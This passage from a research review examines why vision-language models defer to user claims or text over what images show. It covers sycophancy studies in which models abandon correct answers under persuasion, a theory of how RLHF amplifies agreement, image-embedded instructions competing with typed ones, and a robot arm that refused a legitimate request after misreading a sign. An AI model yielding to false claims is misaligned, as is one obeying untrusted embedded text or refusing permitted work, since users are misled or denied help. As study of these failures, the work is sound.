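Going from level 1 to level 2 adds a false claim but also replaces odd images with ordinary ones, so the difference in scores mixes the two effects. On open questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B drops from 67.88% at level 1 to 40.40% at level 2, which looks like deference to the user. But GPT-5.1 improves from 68.54% to 78.48%, and five of the 12 models do better at level 2. Wang and colleagues take GPT-5.1's rise as a sign of strong reliance on explicit instructions. A simpler explanation is that ordinary images are easier. A green frog is easier to get right than a purple one because it matches the model's expectations.

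Levels 1 and 3 make a better comparison, since both use atypical images and only level 3 adds a false claim. On open questions, all 12 models do worse at level 3, by 3 to 13 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B loses about 9 points, a third of its apparent loss at level 2. On multiple-choice questions, ten models do worse, several by very little, while Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-72B improve slightly. This suggests a false claim from the user hurts performance somewhat, though usually much less than Qwen2.5-VL-7B's level 2 result implies. Question wording may also differ between levels, so even this comparison isn't fully controlled.

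Qwen2.5-VL-7B does badly on open questions at level 2 but loses only 5 points on the multiple-choice version. One possible reason is that the open version asks the model to explain the scene under the false premise. That request is partly a command, so a model that accepts the premise may be doing what the user asked. Many errors were also unrelated to the falsehood. Across all open questions, these made up 33.32% of answers, while 17.1% of answers matched the planted or expected falsehood. These shares are only rough, because they leave 49.51% of answers correct, while the accuracies in the main results average about 61%.

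The sample may also be smaller than it appears. The 4,026 items should give 671 for each combination of level and format, but nearly all the published accuracies are exact multiples of 1/302. This suggests that each accuracy is based on about 302 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues attribute level 2 failures to alignment training, meaning instruction tuning and RLHF. They don't test this, because they don't compare any model with its base version. Their closest comparison is between two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, one that answers directly and one that writes out its reasoning first. The reasoning version has a slightly lower robustness score (0.72 versus 0.75), but both versions were extensively tuned. Level 2 failures could also come from poor perception.

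### Arguing a model out of a correct answer

Weak perception is easier to rule out if the test uses only questions the model has already answered correctly. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, did this with a dataset called CONTEXT-VQA. They gave 11 models 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs and kept the 920 that every model got right. For each question, they chose the wrong option with the highest average confidence across the models and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write messages arguing for it.

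One photograph shows birds, and the question is what position the highest one is in. The correct answer is "flight". After the model answers, it receives a message stating that the answer should be "sitting" and not "flight", and it answers again. The four versions of this message rely on simple insistence, supposed visual details such as folded wings, claimed expertise in image processing, and an appeal to a feeling of calm. If the model keeps to the right answer, the persuasion continues for up to four rounds.

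After one round, average accuracy had fallen from 100% to 51.7%, a drop of more than 48.2 points. The averages hide large differences between models and between kinds of message:

| Model | Average (%) | Repetition (%) | Logical argument (%) | Claimed expertise (%) | Emotional appeal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.6 | 62.3 | 90.7 | 93.8 | 91.6 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 26.4 | 79.6 | 86.3 | 87.4 |
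| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.4 | 81.8 | 42.6 | 59.1 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.4 | 59.3 | 10.5 | 16.6 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.3 | 16.9 | 14.0 | 16.7 | 17.5 |
| All 11 models | 51.7 | 50.9 | 43.5 | 51.3 | 61.5 |

Later rounds had less effect than the first. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished at 79.4% and GPT-4o mini at 12.0%. Larger models generally resisted contradiction better than smaller ones in the same family, but high accuracy on the original questions did not guarantee resistance. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had answered 86.7% of the full 2,000 questions correctly, about the same as GPT-4o, but finished at 18.3%, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4o.

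The design lacks a neutral follow-up, such as asking the model to look again without suggesting an answer. Some models may change their answers whenever a user returns to a question, and the test would count those changes as successful persuasion. This can't explain the worst results. GPT-4o mini scored below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so it must often have adopted the user's answer. For a model that ended the round at 60 or 70%, it is harder to say how much of the loss came from the false claim.

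Rabby (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, tested how models respond when a user disputes their moral judgement of an image without offering new evidence. Average sycophancy was 33.5–42.9% for open models and 7.3–16.4% for proprietary ones. Models that were better at correcting their mistakes when challenged also introduced more new ones. CONTEXT-VQA can't detect this trade-off because its user is always wrong.

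Zhang and colleagues found that proprietary models were especially weak against plain repetition, and suggest that this is "perhaps" due to strong tuning for instruction-following. That explanation fits GPT-4o, which resisted arguments and claimed expertise but lost almost three quarters of its correct answers to repetition. It fits Gemini 2.5 Flash poorly, because that model resisted repetition better than any other type of message. The open models are also instruction-tuned, yet one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, resisted repetition best of all 11 models.

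The repeated message is also ambiguous. "The answer should be sitting" makes a claim about the bird, but a model could take it as an instruction to choose that option. If GPT-4o took it that way, its low score reflects obedience and is weak evidence of how it would answer a user who simply wanted to know. A system prompt reminder to examine the image and answer consistently with it raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 26.4% to 31.9% when the user repeated the message. The same reminder raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 16.9% to 33.2%, but about two thirds of its answers were still wrong.

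### Deferring to a person or to a sentence

If models give in because they have learned to please people, they should give in more often when the user makes the claim more personal. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on this from five recent reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The models read clocks, interpret pathology images, solve mathematical problems with figures, and judge photographs in which stereotypes suggest an answer. As in CONTEXT-VQA, the study counts only questions that the model had answered correctly without pressure.

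The user's false answer came in five forms: a bare statement, a stated belief, an expression of confidence, a claim to authority and an appeal to what others think. When question and claim arrived together, the models adopted the false answer most often after a bare statement, in 57.91% of cases on average. The rate was 45.11% for claims to authority, 39.78% for appeals to what others think, about 30% for stated beliefs and about 24% for expressions of confidence. When Islam and colleagues tried three paraphrases of each form, wording made some difference, but the differences between forms were about twice as large as those between paraphrases.

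This result is hard to explain by sycophancy alone. The phrasings that stressed the user's conviction were the least effective, and the most effective phrasing was the one most like a caption. The models seem to respond more to a flat statement of fact than to the person making it. Alternatively, developers may have used preference training to make these models resist obvious social pressure, which would have reduced the effect of the user's conviction but not that of plain statements. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing earlier versions of the same models.

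The pathology results may overstate sycophancy. The user's false answer was the opposite of the true one, so any change from a correct answer counted as agreement with the user, even if the model was only guessing both times. The rates also depend heavily on the model and the setting. In the single-turn setting they averaged 17.01% for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and 59.63% for Mistral-Small-4. When the user raised the false answer only after the model had replied, Grok-4.2-Reasoning's average fell from 36.87% to 10.78%, while Claude-Sonnet-4.6's rose from 40.07% to 51.23%. Having its earlier reasoning in view evidently helped Grok resist the false answer but did not help Claude.

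### One command in text, another in the image

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, tested conflicts between instructions, which are neither true nor false. They wrote 21 pairs of harmless instructions, each pair impossible to satisfy in a single response. One instruction might ask for the word "HELLO" and the other for "GOODBYE", or one for a sentence about a cat and the other for a sentence about a dog. Other pairs contrasted upper case with lower case and French with German. The model received one instruction as typed text and the other as a picture of written words, with identical framing and no system prompt.

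When only one instruction was present, all six models followed it almost every time, whether it was typed or in the picture, so they could read the pictured words and act on them. When both were present, every model favoured the typed instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about twice as likely to follow the typed instruction as the pictured one, and Kimi-K2.6 was about 300 times as likely. The researchers swapped which instruction went into the picture and which input came first, so neither the content nor the order explains the preference. The 300 figure is imprecise because Kimi-K2.6 followed the picture only about once in 420 conflicting queries.

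*Render Before Reading* proposes a version of the instruction-tuning claim as its explanation. Tuning examples present instructions as text and images as material to describe or answer questions about. A model trained this way would learn to follow typed instructions but mostly not those shown in images. LLaVA's training data, which includes typed questions about a photograph of a car park, fits this description. The researchers also compared base models with tuned ones, but they call this comparison correlational.

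The preference isn't obviously a fault. People photograph letters, signs, forms and screens, and somebody else usually wrote the words on them. A user who asks for a summary of a photographed letter doesn't want the model to carry out the letter's demands. Typed text more often comes from the user, so favouring it is a reasonable way to guess whose instructions to follow. Zhang and colleagues see the gap as useful because it stops untrusted documents from taking control of a model.

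Favoring typed instructions over pictured ones is a crude rule about authority, though. A user who photographs a handwritten note asking for an answer in French, to save typing, has as much right to one as a user who types the request. Typed text in the prompt may also be pasted from an email written by a stranger. An instruction's authority depends on who wrote it and in what role, and the channel is only a clue to that. Developers can train for roles directly, as *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) does by teaching models to put the system instruction above a conflicting user request, whether the request is typed or pictured. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, nothing indicated that either instruction had more authority, so a person given both might well have asked which one to follow.

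### Obeying words and believing them

A preference for typed commands doesn't imply a preference for typed facts. Lee and colleagues tested 13 models on passages that contradicted the models' memory, and the models' answers agreed with a passage more often when it was shown as a picture than when it was given as text. But when a command competed with a typed one, putting it in a picture made models less likely to follow it. The two findings come from studies that used different models and materials, so the contrast is only suggestive. If it holds, a general trust in typed text doesn't explain why models favor typed commands.

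Models can also follow words inside an image over what the rest of the image shows. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes a line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" written over it, and asks models to name the animal they see. Six of the seven models answered "dog" in all 50 trials, in English and again in Chinese. Grok 4 Fast answered "cat" 12 times in English and never in Chinese. A line drawing has few visual details, so models might have answered "cat" more often if shown a photograph. A habit of treating labels as true explains this result well, but obedience and a wish to agree with the user do not, because the word was not an instruction and no user had endorsed it.

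### A robot arm among written words

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, observed both kinds of mistake in a physical robot arm that used GPT-4o to plan its actions. In one case, a user asked the arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, and the agent did so despite a handwritten note in view of the camera that read "The paint is not dry, do not touch!" In the other case, the agent treated the words "stop look around" in a nearby artwork as a safety warning and refused a legitimate request.

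A fixed preference for the user's typed words would explain only the first case, and a fixed preference for words in the scene would explain only the second. These single demonstrations show that one model can make both mistakes, but not how often either happens.

The wet-paint note also shows the limits of a sensible rule about orders. Even if the agent was right that a note from an unknown person had no authority to forbid touching, the note still contained the information that the paint was wet, which the user apparently lacked and would have wanted to know. Someone with no duty to obey the note would still take it into account, perhaps by asking the user whether to go on. A model that doesn't treat written words in the scene as commands should still consider the information in them.

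In wider tests of seven models without added safeguards, Chang and colleagues placed helpful or misleading words in images and checked whether the resulting plan moved closer to what the words called for or to what the user had asked. GPT-4o followed helpful words 65.0% of the time and misleading ones 8.0%, while Gemini-2.5-Pro followed 45.3% and 5.5%. Claude-3.5-Sonnet did worse than chance at telling them apart, following 9.3% of the helpful words and 11.5% of the misleading ones. GPT-5 followed none of the misleading words, but this shows little judgement because it also followed only 3.7% of the helpful ones, even though it had read overlaid text well in a separate check.

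## Theory: why agreeing data could teach a model to trust text

A model can learn to prefer text without being rewarded for obedience if the text in its training data is usually right. Suppose each example contains an image, a yes-or-no question about it, and a sentence that answers the question. The model reads the image correctly 90% of the time, the sentence is correct 98% of the time, and the errors are independent. The sentence is right and the model's reading wrong in 9.8% of examples (0.98 × 0.10), while the reverse is true in 1.8% (0.02 × 0.90). So when the two disagree, the odds are 49 to 9 that the sentence is right.

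A model whose probabilities match these odds gives the text's answer a probability of 49/58, or about 84%. If it always outputs its most likely answer, it follows the text every time. Deng and colleagues had their ten models answer this way, so a moderate learned preference could appear in their results as complete deference. If the training text had been right only 70% of the time, the odds would have been 27 to 7 in favour of the image, and the model would give the image's answer a probability of about 79%.

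Training data in which the text and image always agree can also teach a model to prefer text, because the model may still misread some of the images. If every sentence is right and the model misreads one image in ten, the text and image will seem to disagree in a tenth of the examples, and the text will be right in all of those cases.

### When the two sources never disagree

Now suppose the model reads every training image correctly and every sentence is true. The data then contain no disagreements, real or apparent, and can't settle how much weight each source deserves. Let $x_T$ be the text's answer and $x_I$ the image's, each +1 for yes and −1 for no, and let the model score "yes" by

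$$s = w_T x_T + w_I x_I .$$

If $x_T$ and $x_I$ are always equal, only the sum $w_T + w_I$ affects the training loss (the penalty for bad predictions). Models with $(w_T, w_I)$ set to $(3, 1)$, $(2, 2)$ or $(1, 3)$ therefore fit the data equally well. But when the text supports yes and the image supports no, the score is $w_T - w_I$, and the probability of the text's answer is 88%, 50% or 12%, respectively.

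The starting weights and how easily each signal is learned determine which of these models training produces. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its input. If the inputs are equally strong, both weights grow by the same amount and any initial gap between them remains. If the text signal is three times as strong, its weight grows three times as fast, and each unit of that weight also adds three times as much to the score. If both weights start at zero, the text therefore contributes nine times as much to the score as the image, even though the two are equally reliable. The weights that Barua and colleagues fitted to trained models describe such a split, but not how training produced it.

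Experiments on small networks show both influences. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) trained networks on two identical copies of one input. Many still relied mainly on one copy, but across training runs they favoured neither copy on average. When the inputs were different, the networks tended to favour the same one across runs, which the paper attributes to their learning from it faster. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) constructs a case in which training favours a quickly learned input even though it does less to reduce the overall loss.

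*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates how well a feature predicts the right answer from how easily a network can extract it, which the paper calls availability. Its experiments used generated datasets with two features, one made more available by scaling it up. When both features predicted the answer 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they did so even when it was the worse predictor. Deeper networks had a stronger bias, while linear models had little. The two features sometimes disagreed in this data, so a modest number of conflicting examples may not be enough to correct a deep network's bias. High agreement may strengthen this bias, since *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with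 the right answer rose.

Text is plausibly the more available source in a vision-language model, given how much of it the backbone has learned from. *When Language Overrules* (2025) adds a reason from earlier work, which is that text carries more information for its length than raw images or sound. On this account the text-volume and agreeing-pairs claims can both be true. Text-heavy pretraining makes text easy to use, and agreeing pairs then give the model no reason to change its preference. (In robot data the redundancy often runs the other way, because the scene already gives away the task.)

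The two-source picture applies only to text that contains an answer, and much tuning text doesn't. For example, "What type of vehicle is in the image?" gives the model almost no information about the vehicle. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) measured how much a model's predictions improved during visual instruction tuning, once with the full input and once with the text alone. The two improvement curves were nearly identical, which suggests that most of the improvement didn't depend on the image. In preference training with DPO, the gain on preferred responses was larger with the text alone than with the image included. But some of this improvement could come from learning the expected style and format. The paper's "language bias" also refers to associations stored in the model, so its result is evidence that training underuses images, but it doesn't show that training teaches models to believe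 captions.

### A theorem about the volume of text

Deng and colleagues offer a formal argument for the text-volume claim. They assume that a developer pools $N$ text-only examples with $M$ image-text examples and chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss on the pool. They also assume bounded weights and a bounded loss. With high probability, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the expected loss on new text-only data is then at most

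$$\varepsilon_{\text{appr}}^{\text{txt}} + \frac{M}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}} + \varepsilon_{\text{gen}},$$

and the expected loss on new image-text data is at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{appr}}^{\text{mul}} + \frac{N}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}} + \varepsilon_{\text{gen}}.$$

The approximation error $\varepsilon_{\text{appr}}$ is the lowest expected loss that any allowed parameter setting can reach on that type of data. The generalisation error $\varepsilon_{\text{gen}}$ accounts for training on a finite sample. It is the same in both bounds and shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N+M}$. The cross-modal error $\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$ is the largest gap, over all allowed parameter settings, between a model's expected loss on image-text data and on text-only data.

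If there are nine text-only examples for every image-text example ($N = 9M$), the cross-modal term is $0.1\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$ for text-only data and $0.9\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$ for image-text data. Intuitively, the chosen parameters mainly suit the text-only examples because these make up 90% of the pool. Deng and colleagues infer that vision-language models have a larger loss on image-text data, and that this may make them favour text.

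The theorem doesn't support that inference, because both expressions are upper limits on loss, and a higher limit doesn't imply a higher loss. With $\varepsilon_{\text{cross}} = 0.5$, the cross-modal terms are 0.05 and 0.45, but the model could still do better on image-text data than on text alone. The limits may also be very loose, because $\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$ is the worst gap over all allowed settings, including ones that no sensible training run would reach.

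Even if the loss on image-text data were higher, that wouldn't show that the model follows the text when it conflicts with the image. The theorem concerns new examples drawn from the same distributions as the training data, where text and image nearly always agree. The purple frog with a green caption would be unusual in either distribution. An image-text example also contains text, so a high loss on such examples doesn't show which part of the input the model handles badly.

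The theorem has no term for instruction tuning either. It treats every example alike, whether from pretraining or tuning, and assumes the developer trains on all of them at once. In practice, developers train the backbone on text first and add images later, and this order could matter a lot if early training makes text easier to use. The theorem is compatible with the text-volume claim but doesn't establish it, and has no bearing on whether instruction tuning adds to the problem.

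### What tuning does to supplied text and memory

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) studied how learning during instruction tuning depends on whether the context, meaning information supplied in the prompt, agrees with what the model remembers from pretraining. Their models process only text.

They tuned Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three common instruction datasets and tested them every 50 steps on questions whose context contradicted well-known facts. In one test passage, an earthquake in 2030 leads the Afghan government to move its capital from Kabul to Herat, and the model has to name the capital. In another test, the model is instructed to end the saying "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy".

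Tuning at first made the models follow the context more, then less. On one dataset, Llama2-7B's rate of following the context rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%. Its average score on standard benchmarks kept improving during the decline. The peak often came well before the model had seen the whole tuning set once, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause. Telling the model to answer only from the context didn't prevent the decline.

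Goyal and colleagues then removed different kinds of examples from the data to find the cause:

| Tuning data | Result for context reliance |
|---|---|
| Alpaca without examples naming countries or capitals (5% of the set) | Rises, then falls |
| Only the Alpaca examples that include a context (about 30%) | Rises, then falls |
| SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word | Rises, then falls |
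| Alpaca without the 25% of examples whose answers were easiest to predict with no context | Barely falls |
| SQuAD with the same kind of filtering | Does not fall |

The harmful examples seem to be those in which the context is redundant. For example, if a prompt asks which country Lionel Messi plays for and includes an overview of his career, the model can answer from memory. Removing data doesn't by itself explain the improvement, since the context-only version of Alpaca left out about 70% of the set and the decline still occurred.

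Their theoretical explanation uses a transformer with one layer and one attention head, the component that sets how much each input token contributes to the answer. Each training example lists a context, a subject and a relation, as in [Bangkok, Thailand, capital]. In some examples, the model can find the answer only in the context. In others, it has memorised the fact, so the subject alone points to the answer more strongly than the context does.

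Before tuning, the model does badly on the examples that need the context. These therefore have the largest effect on the first update, which moves attention towards the context. Once the model does well on them, the redundant examples have more influence, and for those it can reduce the loss further by attending to the subject. The second update moves attention back. If $c$ is the context's answer in a conflict, $a$ is the memorised one, and

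$$M_C^{(t)} = \frac{P_t(c)}{P_t(c) + P_t(a)}$$

is the context's share of their combined probability after $t$ updates, Goyal and colleagues prove that $M_C^{(1)}$ is larger than both $M_C^{(0)}$ and $M_C^{(2)}$. The proof requires at least as many examples that need the context as redundant ones, a suitable learning rate, and updates only to the part of the model that sets attention. It covers just two updates, so the filtering experiments are better evidence about full-sized models.

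They also tried adding examples in which a substituted name made the context contradict what the model had memorized. When these amounted to 10% of the size of Alpaca, Llama2-7B got better at following altered biographies, which resemble the added examples, but not at completing the altered sayings. Its accuracy on SQuAD, where the context is true, fell from 76% to 62%.

### From memory and context to text and images

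Applied to vision-language models, this mechanism explains neglect of the image better than trust in a false caption. If the backbone already predicts that frogs are green, a training photograph of a green frog adds little, and tuning on many such photographs could teach the model to rely on memory instead of the image. A caption reading "the frog is green" is also redundant, so tuning could weaken the model's reliance on captions too. For a purple frog captioned as orange, the mechanism favours the answer "green", which matches neither the image nor the caption. All of this is extrapolation, because Goyal and colleagues tested no images.

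Models learn to rely on supplied text when it is useful during training. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 language models on questions in health, economics, law and psychology with varying amounts of context. More context in training raised accuracy when the test context was supportive, but generally lowered it when the context was missing or wrong. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* also found that models trained with context relied more on the supplied text and less on memory.

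These results fit with those of Goyal and colleagues if training increases reliance on whichever source adds something the model can't easily get elsewhere. Captions would then gain trust when they identify a blurry object, but not when they repeat the obvious. None of the three studies tests this explanation directly. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) suggests more simply that reliance on context declines because few examples in ordinary tuning sets depend on it. That may contribute, but it doesn't account for the decline on SQuAD, where every question comes with a passage containing the answer.

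### How preference training can amplify agreement

Nothing so far involves a wish to please the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formal account of how preference training could make a model agree with false claims more often. For a prompt $x$ in which the user states something false, let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if the response $y$ agrees and 0 if it corrects the user. The reward model gives the response a score $r(x,y)$. Idealised preference training turns the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ into

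$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the training and $Z_x(\beta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Training therefore changes the probability of agreeing by exactly

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(A,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z_x(\beta)},$$

with the covariance taken over the starting model's responses. For weak training this is approximately

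$$\beta\, p\,(1-p)\,\left(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\right),$$

where $p$ is the starting model's probability of agreeing and the bars denote average rewards. Weak training therefore increases sycophancy on a prompt if agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than correcting ones, and reduces it if they earn less.

Suppose a user says a purple frog is green, and the model agrees 40% of the time. If agreement earns a reward of 1 and correction earns 0, training with $\beta = 0.5$ raises the rate of agreement to about 52%. If the model initially agrees 1% of the time, the rate rises to only 1.6%. So preference training of this kind amplifies an existing tendency and has little effect on a model that is already sure of what it perceives.

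The reward model learns its scores from people who compare pairs of responses. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores is the log-odds that people prefer the first response to the second. Shapira and colleagues consider pairs with one agreeing and one correcting response. They show that if the model fits people's choices, agreement earns the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds favour agreement. If the fit is imperfect, the average log-odds have to exceed a margin that depends on the size of the error.

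A majority preference for agreement does not guarantee that training makes a model agree more. Suppose a model has ten equally likely agreeing responses and one correcting response. People prefer each of nine agreeing responses to the correction by 55 to 45, but prefer the correction to the tenth by 99 to 1. The average log-odds of preferring an agreeing response to the correction are about −0.28, so weak training makes the model agree less. Stronger training can reverse this result. At $\beta = 1$, the model agrees more than it did before training, because the nine mildly popular responses gain probability while the unpopular one nearly disappears.

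Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement. They took text-only factual questions in which the user expressed doubt or suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts as the number of candidates grew, and less common on the rest. Across the full set, a model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than its instruction-tuned predecessor.

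This is the clearest explanation of how preference training could lead to deference, but it depends on what people reward. The analysis also assumes unlimited comparison data and exact optimisation, which real training only approximates. For images, the effect may depend largely on whether the people comparing responses check the picture. If the text called a purple frog green, they would probably notice and reward a response that corrected it. A wrong reading of a medical scan would be harder to catch.

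### Predictions that separate the theories

The two-source example lets us predict more exactly how conflicting pairs would affect the preference for text if the agreeing-pairs claim is right. If a model reads images correctly 90% of the time, its preference for text should disappear once the text is also wrong 10% of the time. If the data had only left the weights undetermined, far fewer conflicts might be enough, though Hermann and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this. Deng and colleagues' argument predicts no particular change when conflicting pairs replace agreeing ones, because $N$ and $M$ stay the same. In their argument, the preference depends on the share of text-only data.

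The accounts also differ on when reliance changes. Goyal and colleagues' account predicts that reliance on a supplied source can rise and then fall within a single tuning run, so comparing a model only before and after tuning could be misleading. Llama2-7B's reliance was 30% before tuning and roughly 35% after, but it doubled in between. The preference-training account places the change at a later stage and allows it to go in either direction, depending on the reward. It also predicts a larger effect when the user endorses the false claim than when the same claim appears in an unattributed caption. The other accounts predict this difference only if user statements and captions differed in reliability or usefulness during training.

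How a false claim is worded may matter too. In three families of text-only models, *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found that instruction-tuned versions followed brief false statements less often than their base versions did, but still accepted false claims in coherent passages. This pattern would not appear if instruction tuning raised or lowered trust in all supplied text equally. A model could learn it from data in which well-written passages are usually right and bare contradictions often aren't. If so, adding fluent false captions to the training data should weaken the model's trust in fluent captions more than adding crude false ones would.

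## Comparing models before and after instruction tuning

If instruction tuning makes models trust text over what they perceive, a tuned model should follow false text more often than its base model. The most direct test is to compare the two. They have the same architecture, size and pretraining data, so any difference in how often they follow false text comes from some later stage of training. Developers of open models often publish both versions, and a few publish a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's parameters) after every stage of training.

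Differences in prompt format complicate the comparison between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The tuned model is trained with a chat template, which marks which words come from the user and which from the model. The base model's training data contains few such markers. Researchers can give both versions the same plain text, which is unfamiliar to the tuned model, or give each its usual format, but then the prompts differ as well as the models.

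The two versions also fail differently. A base model may stray from the question or make up another one, while a tuned model may decline to choose between the answers. Any rule for discarding such responses changes which questions remain in the comparison. The "instruct" version a developer releases has usually had preference training and reinforcement learning as well as supervised tuning.

Most of the evidence comes from tests of text-only models, in which a statement in the prompt conflicts with something the model learned in pretraining. That learned knowledge stands in for the image in a multimodal test.

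### Short false statements and longer passages

*Rewired or Gated?* compares base and tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B on facts about athletes, languages, company headquarters and capital cities. Each prompt contains a false statement, such as that Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball, and then starts the same sentence again for the model to finish ("Lionel Messi plays the sport of"). In another version, several sentences support the same falsehood with invented details, such as Messi joining the NBA. The table shows the share of prompts on which each model gave the false answer.

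| Model | Short statement, base (%) | Short statement, tuned (%) | Passage, base (%) | Passage, tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Tuning made all three models much less likely to follow the short statement, which is the opposite of what the instruction-tuning claim predicts. Tuning did little to reduce how often they followed the passage.

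Refusals don't explain the fall. The tuned Gemma model gave neither answer on 48 of 870 prompts, up from none before tuning, but that is under 6%, and the fall was 50 points. The rates also barely changed when the researchers scored the model by which of the two answers it gave the higher probability, instead of by what it wrote.

A bigger problem is that the two versions may be doing different tasks. A base model has learned to continue documents, and a document containing the claim that Messi plays basketball will probably repeat it, so repetition is a good prediction whatever the model has learned about Messi. A tuned model has had far more training in giving correct answers and may treat the same prompt as a factual question. The fall could therefore come from the change of task rather than a change in how much the model trusts text.

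The contrast between the short statement and the passage is also hard to interpret. The passage is more convincing, but it also repeats the false answer three to five times and ends with an explicit question. Any of these differences could explain why the tuned models followed it. The sample is narrow too, since about 70% of the prompts for Llama and Qwen are about which sport an athlete plays.

The researchers then looked for the attention heads that most affected the choice between the prompt's answer and the memorised one. With short statements, eight or nine of the ten most influential heads were the same before and after tuning. Disabling the five heads that most favoured the prompt's answer lowered the Gemma base model's rate of following it by 83 points. In the tuned model, the same kind of intervention lowered the rate by 34 points, partly because the rate started lower. Disabling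 five random heads had almost no effect. Tuning seems to have changed how strongly existing heads act without replacing them, so the mechanism that weighs the prompt against memory was already in the base model.

### What the chat template changes

Using plain text for both versions makes the inputs identical, but people normally use tuned models with a chat template. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* showed in 2024 that the template can change the result. The researchers hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park inside long, irrelevant text and checked whether eight open models could retrieve it.

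Most tuned models made more errors than their base models when prompted with the chat template. Removing the template reduced their errors, in some cases to below the base model's. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, retrieved 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it. The tuned models could evidently still find information in the prompt.

When the template marked the text as the user's, the models also gave that text less attention and gave more to their own response. When the researchers manually raised attention to the user's text, Llama-2-13B-Chat's score rose to 93.8%, recovering part of the loss.

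The researchers suggest the cause is a shortage of tuning examples that depend on the supplied text. By their measure, such examples made up only 10 to 23% of the instructions in three common tuning sets. They added a marker to those instructions during training and used it again at test time. For Llama-2-7B tuned on one set of conversations, retrieval rose from 34% to 70%. With another tuning set, retrieval was already above 98% and fell slightly.

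This test contains no false statement, so it measures whether models find text, not whether they trust it. The test also can't explain the fall in *Rewired or Gated?*, because neither version there had a template. But it means that a comparison in plain text may misjudge how much a tuned model relies on the prompt in ordinary use.

### Agreement and yielding at each stage

Comparing a base model with its final release can't show which training stage caused a difference between them. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at every published training stage of three open text-only models to test the common view that preference training is its main cause.

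The researchers used three tests. In the opinion test, a user describes their background and beliefs and asks which of two positions the model supports, so agreeing with the user 50% of the time would mean no tendency to side with them. The rebuttal test measures how often the model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one under pressure, using questions in mathematics and medicine. The social test counts how many responses to requests for personal advice validate the user, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise.

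| Test | Model | Base (%) | After supervised tuning (%) | After preference training (%) | Final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttal | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
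| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the change had happened by the end of supervised tuning, when all three models had become more likely to agree with opinions but less likely to yield to rebuttals. But OLMo 3's largest rise in opinion agreement came after preference training, in a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check.

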